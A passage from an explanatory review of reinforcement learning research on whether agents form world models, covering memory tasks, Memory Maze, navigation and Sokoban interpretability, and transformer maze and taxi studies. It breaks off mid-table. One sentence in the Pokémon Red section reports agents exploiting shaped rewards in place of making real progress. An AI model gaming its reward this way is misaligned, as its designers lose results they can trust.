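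How the learner used the model mattered just as much. The best version trains its policy on both real and imagined experience, but adds the imagined experience only once the model has seen enough data to be reliable. Without this delay, the reward fell to 33.54 per cent. Training on imagined experience alone gave 55.02 per cent, almost exactly what the model-free learner got.

The model helped most with the rarer achievements. Dedieu and colleagues also calculated a score that gives extra weight to achievements the agent seldom reaches. The best model-based learner scored 27.91 per cent and the model-free learner 16.77 per cent, a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio for the ordinary reward was 1.2.

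Both learners took the same number of steps in the game, but the model-based learner used much more computation. The model-free learner also discards each batch of experience soon after training on it, whereas the model trains repeatedly on stored experience. Part of the model-based learner's advantage could therefore come from reusing old data, which doesn't require a model.

### Pokémon Red and shaped rewards

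In the role-playing game *Pokémon Red*, the player explores a large region, trains a team of creatures and completes a long series of tasks. Doors and paths often stay closed until something happens elsewhere, and the screen shows only the player's immediate surroundings. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a small model-free agent that plays from the start of the game through Cerulean City, early in the story. Another group reported in 2025 that a model-free agent with fewer than 10 million weights had finished the game, with some simplifications.

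If the only reward were for finishing the game, a learner that began by pressing buttons at random would almost certainly never receive it. But both groups used *shaped* rewards, which are extra rewards for signs of progress, such as reaching new places and completing events in the story. An agent in unexplored territory earned a reward every few steps, and story events added rewards at stages along the route, so rewards were hardly rare any more.

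These agents show that a long game with much hidden state doesn't by itself require a learned model. But their designers knew which events lead to the end of the game and built that knowledge into the reward, so the results don't show what a learner can do without frequent feedback. Reward shaping also has risks, and *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* reports ablations in which agents exploited particular rewards instead of making progress in the game.

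### Stored experience as a model

Most of the model-free Atari players store their experience and learn from it repeatedly, a technique called *experience replay*. Hado van Hasselt and his co-authors asked in 2019 what a learned model could add to this. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) restates the argument that stored experience is already a perfect model of everything the agent has observed, since it records exactly what happened after each action. A learned model can only approximate those records.

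Replay can help an agent learn more from each success in the lock with a visible display. Suppose an agent pressing at random finally opens the lock. If it is a Q-learner that updates each estimate only when it makes a press, it learns from this success only that the twentieth press is valuable. To learn the value of the nineteenth, it has to reach that step again, and so on back to the start. With replay, it can go through its stored presses in reverse order and learn the value of all 20 after a single success.

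Replay, or learning from stored experience, also helps explain some of the gains made by agents without a model. Kapturowski and colleagues made their agent faster partly by having it replay experience more often. Dedieu and colleagues note that on a benchmark that allows only 100,000 steps per Atari game, well-tuned model-free methods such as BBF can beat more sophisticated model-based ones.

However, a learned model has an advantage over replay if it correctly predicts the results of actions the agent hasn't tried in a given situation. Young and colleagues give the example of an agent that once found food by crossing a stream on a fallen tree. Another time, it pushed over a rotten tree and gained nothing. Now it sees food across a stream and a rotten tree on the bank. Replay contains no record of pushing a tree in this situation, so it gives the agent no reason to try. A model that has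 learned that rotten trees fall when pushed, wherever they stand, can predict that pushing this one would make a bridge.

A value network can also generalise from one situation to another, so it isn't obvious that a model should do it better. Young and colleagues answer this with a theorem about deterministic tasks with a known reward function. They compare two ways of using data to narrow down a set of possible value functions. The first discards every model that conflicts with the data and keeps the value functions of the rest. The second keeps every value function that satisfies, for each observed step from s to s′,

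Q(s, a) = r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

In this equation, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the best next action. The theorem shows that starting with models always rules out at least as many value functions, and sometimes more.

In the tree example, suppose there are two possible worlds, one in which pushing a rotten tree topples it and one in which pushing does nothing. The agent topples a rotten tree where there is no food, which immediately rules out the second world. But in both worlds, standing there is worth nothing whether or not the tree has fallen, so the value functions of both satisfy the equation. A learner that looks only at values can't use this observation. This matters most when rewards are rare, because most of the agent's experience then has no effect on its score.

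The theorem also shows that the advantage disappears when the effect of each action in each state is independent of all the others, as in a plain table. An agent that sees one tree fall then learns nothing about the next, and both methods leave exactly the same value functions possible.

Young and colleagues tested this idea with neural networks in mazes of three by three squares. They gave all the learners complete data from mazes with one wall, varied how much data they provided from mazes with two, and tested the learners on the two-wall mazes. Each update used the same number of real or imagined steps for every learner. The model-free learner used replay, while the model-based ones trained on imagined sequences of either one or ten steps.

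Every learner succeeded when given all the data from the test mazes. With data only from the path to the goal, the model-free learner failed but both model-based learners succeeded. The learner that simulated ten steps still succeeded when the data covered only the square furthest from the goal, because it could work out the rest of the path. All of them failed without any data from the test mazes. The model had evidently learned that walls block movement in much the same way everywhere, although this rule was not built into the network.

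The learners could see all the walls, though, and the researchers had chosen the data for them, so the experiment tests generalisation without hidden state or exploration. Young and colleagues also studied learners that gather their own experience in larger tasks. In one, the agent has n actions and must take each once in a particular order, so random play succeeds with probability 1/nⁿ, or one in 3,125 for n = 5. Models again helped in such tasks, which have many possible states but simple parts, but the researchers occasionally moved the agent to a rewarding state at random so that it could learn what a reward looked like. They argue that finding a reward for the first time is often much harder than working out how to get it again.

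### When the reward changes

*Experience replay* stores rewards, and a value network learns what actions are worth under those rewards. Suppose the key game changes so that the point is behind a window instead of the locked door. The player's old value estimates still lead it to the door. A model of the rooms is still correct, and the player can use it to find a route to the window once it knows the point is there.

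*Investigating the Role of Model-Based Learning in Exploration and Transfer* (2023) tests this advantage. Agents first explored without a task and then had to learn one with a new reward. The researchers used Crafter, the game on which Craftax-classic is based, and two sets of robot tasks, including some that differed substantially from what the agents had encountered while exploring. Model-based agents did better than controlled model-free ones, and ablations showed that both the model and the policy from the exploration phase contributed to the benefit.

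This is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem about agents that can pursue many goals. Montezuma's Revenge always has the same rewards, so it is a poor test of how much a model helps when goals vary. A player whose goal changes from level to level has much more use for what it has learned about the rooms and doors.

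## Learners with and without a model in tasks that test memory

A player that finds rewards easily can still do badly because it forgets what it has seen. Researchers study this problem with tasks where rewards are frequent and exploring is easy, so that most failures come from losing track of things that are out of sight.

### Learning a memory from reward

A recurrent model-free learner starts with no useful memory and has to develop one. At each step t, a network computes a new memory state from the old one, the last action and the current observation:

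mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).

The agent's *actor* uses mₜ to choose an action, and its *critic* uses mₜ to estimate how much reward will follow. Training changes the weights to reduce the error in that estimate, working backwards from the current step through earlier ones. In a T-maze, the critic's estimates at the junction are more accurate if the memory state still contains the sign, so training gradually changes f to preserve it, even though no part of the network learns to predict the next observation.

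Many researchers used recurrent learners without a model as a baseline and reported poor results. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, attributed those results to the implementations. Their well-tuned recurrent learner did about as well as six specialised methods, or better, in 18 of the 21 environments that earlier researchers had used to test those methods.

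One of the specialised methods, VRM, is model-based. In its eight tasks, the agent controls a simulated robot and observes only the robot's position or only its velocity. The recurrent learner beat VRM on six of the eight tasks and trained five times as fast.

Some implementation details made a large difference. When the actor and critic shared one memory network, the agent failed to learn either of two simple tasks, apparently because the critic's much larger weight changes overwhelmed the actor's. Separate networks solved the problem. Replacing one standard model-free algorithm with another raised the score on one robot task from 311 to 2,124. Adding past rewards to the input raised the score on another from 982 to 1,345, probably because the rewards helped reveal the robot's hidden speed. The type of recurrent network mattered little.

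Ni and colleagues chose the best of many variants for each set of tasks, so their results show what a recurrent learner can achieve after careful tuning. The tasks also require little memory. An agent can work out a robot's speed from two successive positions, and on one task the score more than doubled when the researchers cut the training sequences from 64 steps to five. The results are good evidence that hidden state doesn't by itself require a model. But a robot's speed affects almost everything it senses, whereas a key in a distant room may not affect what the player sees for hundreds of steps.

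### Long memories and late rewards

The T-mazes that Ni and colleagues designed in 2023 test longer memories and separate memory length from credit assignment length. *Memory length* is how far back an agent has to look to choose well. *Credit assignment length* is how many steps it takes before the best action starts to earn more than the alternatives. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent sees the sign at once, so the memory length is the whole game. The credit assignment length is one step, because the agent receives a small penalty as soon as it falls behind in the corridor and a reward as soon as it makes the correct turn at the junction. In the Active T-Maze, both lengths equal the whole game, because the detour to the sign earns nothing extra until the final turn.

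In the passive version, Transformers remembered the sign for 1,500 steps, but LSTM agents did worse than guessing when they had to remember it for 250. An LSTM's training signal has to pass back through every update of its memory, whereas a Transformer can look up the sign directly. *Memo* (2025) reports that agents that repeatedly summarise their past typically need much more training for the same reason.

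The Transformers learned from reward alone to remember a fact that was out of sight for most of the game, which weakens the claim that hidden state requires a model. A model might have helped in the active version, where they failed. An agent that could predict what the sign would show, and how this would affect its choice at the junction, could work out the value of the detour in advance.

However, a model has to learn the connection between the sign and the reward before it can predict the reward, and a long delay makes this difficult too. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (Samsami, Zholus and colleagues, 2024) tested DreamerV3 on a task in which the first action determines a reward that arrives much later. DreamerV3 learned the connection only for delays of up to about 30 steps, and it had the same limit in a task that required it to remember the first observation. Having a model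 therefore doesn't remove the problem of delay. These results don't show that models make memory worse, since DreamerV3 also has a different memory network from the Transformer agents.

Learning from reward alone can also fail when the information to be remembered affects only a small part of the total reward. In another task used by Ni and colleagues, the agent sees a colour, spends a long time collecting apples for small rewards, and then earns a bonus for going to the matching colour. When agents had to remember the colour for more than 120 steps, even those with Transformers chose little better than an agent without memory, which is right about a third of the time. They did become better at collecting apples. A longer apple phase makes the bonus a smaller share of the total reward, so the agent has less incentive to remember the colour.

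### Returning to objects in Memory Maze

Remembering a colour or a direction takes much less information than remembering a map. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduced a harder test called Memory Maze. The agent sees a newly generated maze from a first-person viewpoint, and the colour of the image's border shows which object to find. The agent earns one point for touching that object, and the border then changes to the colour of another target. The walls and objects stay in place throughout the episode, so remembering them saves time. Some objects are close to the starting point, which makes the first reward easy to find.

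The researchers compared IMPALA, a model-free learner that uses an LSTM, and DreamerV2, an earlier version of DreamerV3. They also tested a version of Dreamer that keeps its memory state from one training sequence to the next, whereas the standard version starts every 48-step sequence with a blank memory. Each agent trained for 100 million steps.

| | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
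| Rooms | 3–4 | 4–6 | 5–6 | 9 |
| Objects | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Score of an agent that sees the full layout | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human player | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer with continuous memory | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |

The human scores come from one person, who played ten episodes at each maze size and scored about three-quarters as much as the agent with the full layout at every size. The better version of Dreamer fell from 95 per cent of that agent's score in the smallest maze to 6 per cent in the largest, and IMPALA fell from 67 to 20 per cent. In the largest maze, the person took about 59 steps per object, IMPALA 226 and Dreamer 714.

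Dreamer, the model-based learner, did better than IMPALA in small mazes and worse in large ones. Pasukonis and colleagues suspect that IMPALA remembers longer because it learns to keep only what helps it get reward, while Dreamer's model learns to store as much about the maze as it can. Bakker hoped for this advantage when he trained his T-maze learner on values alone. But IMPALA wasn't close to solving the problem either. Its score in the largest maze was levelling off at about 28 after 400 million steps.

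A large maze is harder partly because the agent has more to remember, and partly because it may not return to an object for a long time. A map is also more useful in a large maze. With six objects, there are 30 different trips from one object to another, and an agent that stored each route separately would have to relearn many of the same corridors.

### Giving the model a better memory

Samsami and colleagues improved Dreamer's memory in an agent called Recall to Imagine, or R2I. They replaced the recurrent network in DreamerV3's model with layers of a *state space model*, which updates its memory x with each new input u by a linear rule:

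xₙ = A xₙ₋₁ + B uₙ.

Because the rule is linear, a computer can process many steps of a sequence in parallel during training. The matrix A starts with values that help the memory preserve old inputs. The policy needed direct access to x, because without it policy learning could break down in tasks that depend heavily on memory.

R2I retained information for about 100 steps in simple tests, compared with 30 for DreamerV3. On harder versions of a task that requires recalling what appeared up to 64 steps earlier, it beat all 13 model-free learners in a standard comparison. In Memory Maze, it did better than the human player at every maze size except the largest.

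*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) improved on this result. The agent continues to train its model during each test episode. Half of the training sequences come from the current maze and half from earlier ones, which keeps the agent from overfitting to the little it has seen so far. It also retrains its policy on sequences that the updated model generates.

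| Player | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA, 400 million steps | 26.5 | 35.0 | 36.5 | 27.5 |
| R2I, 400 million steps | 33.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 42.0 |
| R2I with training during the episode | 33.8 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 54.1 |
| Human player | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |

With this training, the agent's weights store the current maze as well as general rules. The benefit grew as the agent saw more of the maze, and after 4,000 steps the agent was collecting about 54 per cent more reward per step than ordinary R2I.

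Burchi and colleagues checked whether the extra computation alone could explain such gains. In a two-dimensional version of the largest maze, R2I's score stayed at about 172 when it trained during the episode only on earlier mazes, but rose to 244 when data from the current maze was added. The human score was 201. The method is slow, taking about 39 minutes per episode in the largest three-dimensional maze. They tested it only on model-based learners, so model-free learners might benefit from it too.

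R2I and IMPALA have different memory networks, so R2I's lead may not be due to its model. After 100 million steps in the largest maze, IMPALA had scored 18.5. Of three model-based learners, DreamerV3 had scored 6.0, another had scored 20.3, and an agent with a Transformer in its model had scored 23.1. The choice of memory network therefore made a difference of up to 17.1 points among the model-based learners, while the best of them beat IMPALA by 4.6.

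*Perception into Imagination* (2026) also suggests that performance depends heavily on what the agent remembers. Its agent keeps a separate record of what it has seen, and scored 11.17 in the 13 × 13 maze after a million steps, while R2I scored 6.74 after 3 million. R2I scored 9.36 when given the same processed images and record, and the remaining difference was too uncertain to show which agent was better. The processed images alone didn't help R2I, so the improvement seems to come from the record.

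### Prediction as a training signal

Even if two learners had the same memory network, a model could help one of them in two ways. The agent can use the model to plan or to practise on imagined sequences. Learning to predict observations also trains the agent's memory, because predicting what lies around a corner requires remembering it. In the largest maze, IMPALA finds an object about once every 226 steps, whereas a model can learn from a prediction error at every step. A model-based learner might do better because of this training signal, even if planning contributes nothing.

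Pasukonis and colleagues raised Dreamer's scores by training it to report the objects' true positions, taken from the simulator, in addition to its usual predictions. They did not change how it used its model to train its policy. Its score rose from 21.4 to 37.3 in the 13 × 13 maze and from 5.6 to 14.7 in the largest maze. A real player has no access to these positions, but the experiment shows that poor memory was limiting Dreamer's performance.

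In *Future Prediction Can be a Strong Evidence of Good History Representation*, Kwon, Yang and colleagues (2024) separated prediction from planning more directly. They alternated between two kinds of training. In the first, a memory network learned only to predict future observations. In the second, the network's weights stayed fixed while a model-free algorithm trained a policy to act on its memory state. The agent never planned or practised on imagined sequences, and its memory network was never trained on reward.

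In one of Kwon and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to find a hidden target using its own coordinates and an unreliable signal that told it whether its last move had brought it closer. It did about as well as an agent whose memory was trained on reward, and learned faster. They also found that agents with more accurate predictions tended to earn more reward. This correlation is weaker evidence because they measured it at different points during training, and both prediction and policy would usually improve with time. They acknowledge that learning to act can still be difficult even when the predictions are accurate.

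Learning to predict doesn't always produce a memory that is useful for acting. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents whose state representation came only from training a model on a million steps of random movement. With that representation held fixed, they did worse than agents that had learned to predict and to estimate values together. One possible reason this differs from Kwon and colleagues' result is that their agent kept collecting new data as its policy improved. An agent that moves at random may rarely see the situations that matter later.

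The content of the extra training task matters too. *A Self-Supervised Auxiliary Loss for Deep RL in Partially Observable Settings* (2021) reports that a model-free agent's average return rose from 24.8 to 27.2 when it was also trained to identify, from its memory, which of two recent states came later. This task trains memory without requiring the agent to predict the future. In *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an LSTM agent did no better with an extra branch that learned to choose actions up to ten steps ahead without new observations.

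Training agents to predict observations can improve their performance even when the observations they learn from are wrong. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tested this in text environments by replacing the correct next observations with unrelated ones during training. The agents' predictions became 15 to 62 per cent less accurate, but the agents kept much of their improvement at the tasks. They also considered more actions and got stuck in loops less often than before training. The tasks didn't test memory, but the results show that an improvement after prediction training doesn't prove that an agent has learned how its world works.

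A more decisive test would give several agents the same memory network and vary prediction training and imagined practice separately. None of these experiments does both. Kwon and colleagues still show that an agent can learn a useful memory through prediction and then act without consulting any predictions. Removing their agent's prediction network after training would not change its actions. The agent does have a world model, because its memory state contains the information that the prediction network uses.

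## What is found inside agents trained to navigate and solve puzzles

Kwon and colleagues trained their agent's memory to predict, so it is unsurprising that the memory contained a world model. An agent trained only on reward is a better test of whether successful agents tend to form models. Because no model is built into such an agent, researchers have to look for one in the network's activity.

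Researchers usually start with a *decoder*, a small network trained to predict a chosen fact from another network's activity. If a decoder can predict where the walls are from an agent's memory state, the memory contains that information, but the agent may never use it.

A *memory transplant* tests whether the information in an agent's memory is usable. Researchers copy the agent's memory state into a second agent and check whether the second does better. To find out whether the first agent uses the information itself, they need an *intervention*, in which they change part of its memory and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

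Another weakness of decoders is that they can work out an answer that the memory doesn't directly contain. *Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) measured this in a world model that had learned to predict video of coloured blocks sliding around a room. The model's memory is a grid of cells laid out like the floor. After 70 frames of video, the model had to keep track of the blocks for 70 more steps without any more video. A simple decoder that looked at one cell at a time found 66 per cent of the blocks outside the camera's view, while a decoder with 7 million parameters that looked at the whole grid found 89 per cent. For blocks in view, the two decoders differed by less than a percentage point. Both decoders read the same memory, so how well the model appears to remember where the blocks are depends partly on the decoder.

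A decoder's score means little without a comparison. Researchers often train the same decoder on the memory of an untrained network, or on the raw observations, to see how well it does without anything the agent learned.

### Agents that sense only their own motion

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known search for a map inside a model-free agent. The agents had to walk to a given point in simulated copies of real houses, with no camera and no sense of touch. At each step, an agent received the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, all relative to where it had started. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees to either side, or stop. The walls were hidden state, and an agent could detect one only by walking into it and moving less than the full 25 centimetres.

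Each agent's memory was an LSTM that carried 3,072 numbers from step to step. Nothing in the LSTM's design was specific to space, and the agent had no component that learned to predict observations. Wijmans and colleagues trained the agents for about 2 billion steps in 483 buildings, then tested them in 18 buildings they had never entered, with goals up to 30 metres away. The agents reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time.

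Wijmans and colleagues also measured efficiency, the length of the shortest route as a percentage of the length of the route the agent took. Failures count as zero. The blind agents scored 62.9. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of buildings, succeeded about as often but scored 83.0.

For comparison, the researchers tested a "Bug" algorithm, which heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it gets past. They gave it privileged advice about whether to turn left or right at each wall. It scored 46.0, well below the blind agents, but it always reached the goal without building a map. An agent can therefore succeed at this task without a map, and any argument that it needs one has to be about efficiency.

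When Wijmans and colleagues removed the agents' memory by letting the LSTM process only the current observation, the agents almost always failed. Without memory, an agent can't detect that it has just hit a wall, because it has no record of where it was a step earlier. Performance improved as the researchers let the LSTM process more past steps, up to about 1,000, in which an agent walks 89 metres on average. These agents had trained with unlimited memory and may have been unprepared for losing it. Agents trained with limited memory did better, but even those with 256 steps, the most the researchers could feasibly train, performed worse than agents without a limit.

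Some of what the agents remembered was simple. A linear decoder, which only adds up weighted activities, could be used to detect from the agents' memory whether the last move had ended in a collision. It was right 98 per cent of the time, and 96 per cent when it used only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers. The agents had in effect learned to detect collisions from their position readings. They also spent most of each episode close to a wall, although their reward favoured direct routes.

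### Giving one agent's memory to another

Wall-following and a collision sensor could explain much of the agents' success without a map. To test for something more, Wijmans and colleagues let an agent reach its goal, then copied its memory into a second blind agent that had to make the same trip from the original starting point. The second agent had the same design but had trained with transplanted memories.

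The second agent, which received the first agent's memory, scored 85.0 for efficiency, against 62.9 for the first. This overstates the benefit of the memory, because the researchers had to leave the trips the first agent failed to complete out of the second agent's score. The first agent would have scored about 66 without those trips. Second agents trained for the same job but started with a blank memory are a fairer comparison, and they scored about 72, 13 points below those with a transplant. A third group received the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had led along the first agent's route. These agents did no better than those with a blank memory, so the first agent must have learned how to store what it found.

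The transplanted memory was just as useful for the trip back from the goal to the start, where a stored list of moves would be much less helpful. The second agents also took shortcuts, cutting out many of the first agents' excursions, in which an agent wandered off and came back. In a sample of 216 of the first agents' trips, 62 per cent contained at least one excursion, and these excursions lasted 101 steps on average.

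This is good evidence that the memory contains usable information about the house, but a map is only one explanation for the shortcuts. Wijmans and colleagues trained another decoder to recover the agent's earlier positions from its memory. The decoder was reasonably accurate for most of the route, with an error of about a metre for positions 100 steps in the past, but noticeably less accurate for detours. The memory seems to keep the useful parts of the route and lose the detours. A second agent that follows the remaining parts will take a shorter path without having to plan one.

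That can't account for all the shortcuts, because the second agents sometimes crossed floor that the first agents had not. On trips where the first agent had done worse than average, the second agent was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first one's route, and 0.55 metres on the return trip. These distances are only one or two forward steps, which fits an agent that cuts corners across a room. Cutting corners takes some knowledge of where the open floor is, but it is much less than discovering a new route through a different part of the house.

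The researchers also trained a decoder to draw the floor plan from the agent's memory, marking which spots within 2.5 metres of the agent's route were open floor. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area covered by either. If two plans each cover 100 squares and share 50, for example, the score is 50/150, or 33 per cent. The decoded plans scored 32.5 per cent on average, compared with 12.5 per cent when the same type of decoder used the memory of an untrained network.

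Training clearly made the memory more informative about the layout. But part of each floor plan came from the decoder, which had learned what houses usually look like. When an agent had walked along one wall, for instance, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The memory may be closer to a record of where the agent walked and what it bumped into, with the decoder turning that record into a floor plan.

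Switching off the second agent's position readings tested more directly whether the memory worked as a world model. With only the transplanted memory and its own last action to navigate by, the agent had to keep track of where its moves were taking it. It often completed trips of up to about 5 metres, though it had extra help in training, including a reward for turning in the right direction. A memory that makes such trips possible counts as a map, at least of the immediate surroundings.

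### Agents that can see, and agents that stay at home

Wijmans and colleagues also looked for floor plans in agents with a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in view, but didn't find convincing ones. On the overlap measure, the trained agents' memory scored slightly lower than an untrained network's, at 40.1 per cent against 42.9. On a measure that gives equal weight to open floor and obstacles, it scored higher, at 61.8 per cent against 53.1. The transplant test couldn't show much here, because sighted agents already take nearly the shortest route, which leaves a second agent little room to improve.

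The researchers suspect that the blind agents formed maps because they had no easier way to succeed. An agent that can see a wall has less reason to remember it, much as Brooks argued about his robots. Most games are closer to the sighted agent's situation. In the game with the key and the locked door, the player sees its current room and has to remember only how the rooms connect. A list of rooms and doors would be enough, and a decoder that looks for open floor might miss it. The result shows that a detailed floor plan is hard to find in sighted agents, but they may still have a sparser map, as Wijmans and colleagues mention.

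In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) examined agents that navigate by sight. They found that the agents' memory contained elements of the scene's structure, information gathered during exploration, and "somewhat precise plans over a limited horizon". Agents that navigate by sight can therefore store some information about their surroundings, but elements of a scene are less than a map of a building.

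Agents also didn't form maps when their surroundings never changed. Wijmans and colleagues trained some blind agents in a single house each, with coordinates that stayed the same between trips. These agents learned nearly perfect routes, with an efficiency of 99, and didn't follow walls. In a house they hadn't trained in, they never reached the goal. The agents had stored routes through one building in their weights and had not learned how to explore another. An agent's success in Montezuma's Revenge, where the rooms never change, is therefore poor evidence of what it would do in a new building.

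Two features of the main experiment made learning easier than it is in many games. The first was that, at every training step, the agents earned a reward for getting closer to the goal and lost some for moving away. The simulator measured distance along the shortest walkable route, so the reward also indicated whether an agent was going round an obstacle the right way. The agents did not receive this signal in the tests, but they had learned from it billions of times. Nobody knows whether a map would have emerged, or whether the agents would have learned anything at all, if the only reward had been for arriving.

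The agents also received error-free position readings, so they always knew exactly where they were and could tell apart identical corridors in different parts of a house. They never had to work out which of several identical rooms they were in, which is one of the main things a player without a map has to do.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Transplanting a whole memory doesn't reveal which part of it matters. Researchers have intervened more precisely on agents that play Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a model-free agent called DRC, which plays on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. Its memory has three layers, each laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The agent updates all three layers three times before each move.

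Bush and colleagues guessed that if the agent planned ahead, its memory would contain two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They trained linear decoders to read both facts from the 32 numbers in the agent's memory for that square. These decoders did far better than ones that read the board itself, which suggests that the agent, rather than the decoders, had worked out these facts.

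The decoded directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets across the board. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked and took a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the decoded directions became better predictions of what it later did. These plans appeared in training around when the agent began to solve more levels if given extra time.

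Next came the interventions. For each direction, a linear decoder has a list of 32 weights, w. Bush and colleagues added these weights to the 32 numbers g that the memory holds for a square:

g′ = g + w.

This should make the agent "expect" to move in that direction from that square. The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They changed the agent's memory so that the squares on the short route were marked "never" and the start of the long route was marked with the direction to follow. As a control, they added random weights of a similar size. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route.

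| What the researchers changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path, decoder's weights | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| The agent's own path, random weights | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| A box's path, decoder's weights | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| A box's path, random weights | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Some sets of random weights worked far better than others, so the size of the advantage is uncertain in places. These results are still hard to explain unless the agent acts on the plans in its memory. In many cases, the rest of the decoded plan also changed to fit the new route.

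A world model has to cover moves the agent could make but doesn't, so a plan is not necessarily a world model. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues came closer to finding one in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), where they examined the weights of a DRC network that played on a larger board. They found that individual parts of the network's memory, which they call path channels, stand for particular directions. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

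The weights that connect these channels encode the effect of each move. If a "right" channel is active at one square, they activate it at the next square to the right, because that is where the box will be after the push. Other weights extend paths backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that stop a path from growing. These values then spread back along the path, erasing the last few steps until another path can take over. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the weights as part of a learned model of the game's transition function. The agent learned it from reward, without having to predict the next board.

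They also tested whether the channels matter. Erasing what the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. They then made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but with this change it could solve a 40-by-40 level, because its plans no longer faded over long distances. This result suggests that they had correctly understood what the weights do.

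However, Sokoban has no hidden state. The agent sees the whole board at every step, so it never has to remember a wall or guess what is in the next room. The Sokoban results are still relevant to games with hidden state because they show that a network can learn from reward alone how its world responds and how to plan with that knowledge. But this is knowledge of a game's rules, and it provides no evidence that an agent will also form a map of places it can't see.

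The network's design may have helped too. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and it uses the same weights at every square, so what it learns about a push in one corner applies everywhere on the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

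### Mazes written out as text

Transformers, which have no grid built into them, can also learn to represent a maze's layout. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained two transformers on mazes written as text. Each text lists every pair of connected squares in random order, then the start and the goal, and the network has to write out the path. The two networks learned from solved examples and found the right path in 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes.

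Spies and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder* to find out how the networks stored the connections. This second network describes the first one's activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Because the researchers don't choose the features in advance, they may find things that a decoder trained on a particular question would miss. In one of the transformers, each connection in the maze had its own feature. When the researchers switched on the feature for a connection that didn't exist, the network would often plot a path through the wall. Switching a feature off to close an opening worked less well.

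In the other transformer, each connection involved two features, one specific to that connection and one active for all connections. Spies and colleagues think this is why earlier researchers failed when they used linear decoders to change the behaviour of similar networks. A decoder's weights mix the two features, so adding those weights to the network's activity disturbs both. A failed intervention may therefore mean only that the researcher changed the wrong thing. Similarly, sighted agents may have floor plans that researchers have failed to detect.

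These networks received the complete maze as input, which a player without a map does not have. They had to reorganise a description of the layout, which is much easier than assembling one from what an agent encounters as it moves. Still, the interventions show that a network may rely on an internal copy of the layout even when it was not explicitly trained to build one.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

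Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, gave transformers a task with hidden state. They turned taxi trips in Manhattan into sequences made up of an origin, a destination and then directions such as "north" or "east", which the transformers had to learn to continue. The transformers never saw a map, and the input didn't include the intersection the taxi had reached, so they had to track its position from the directions.

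Three networks were each trained on a different set of routes. The first set contained the shortest route for each trip, the second contained routes that were shortest under randomly altered street lengths, to imitate traffic, and the third contained random drives. All three networks seemed to have learned the city's layout. Almost every turn they proposed was legal, and a linear decoder could usually identify the intersection they had reached by reading their activity. The network trained on shortest routes gave the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips.

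Legal moves are weak evidence of an internal world model, as Vafa and colleagues show with a simplified version of the game Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if the chosen column is already full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, without any record of the game, will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time.

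The researchers therefore devised a stricter test. Suppose two taxis with the same destination reach the same intersection by different routes. The same directions are now possible for both, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. Like the bets that recover a model from an agent's choices, this test needs only the network's outputs.

The networks did badly on it. The table also shows how often they still gave a valid route when the researchers replaced some of their turns with random legal ones to simulate detours.

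| Training routes | Intersection decoded correctly | Same-intersection test passed | Valid routes without detours | Detour at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
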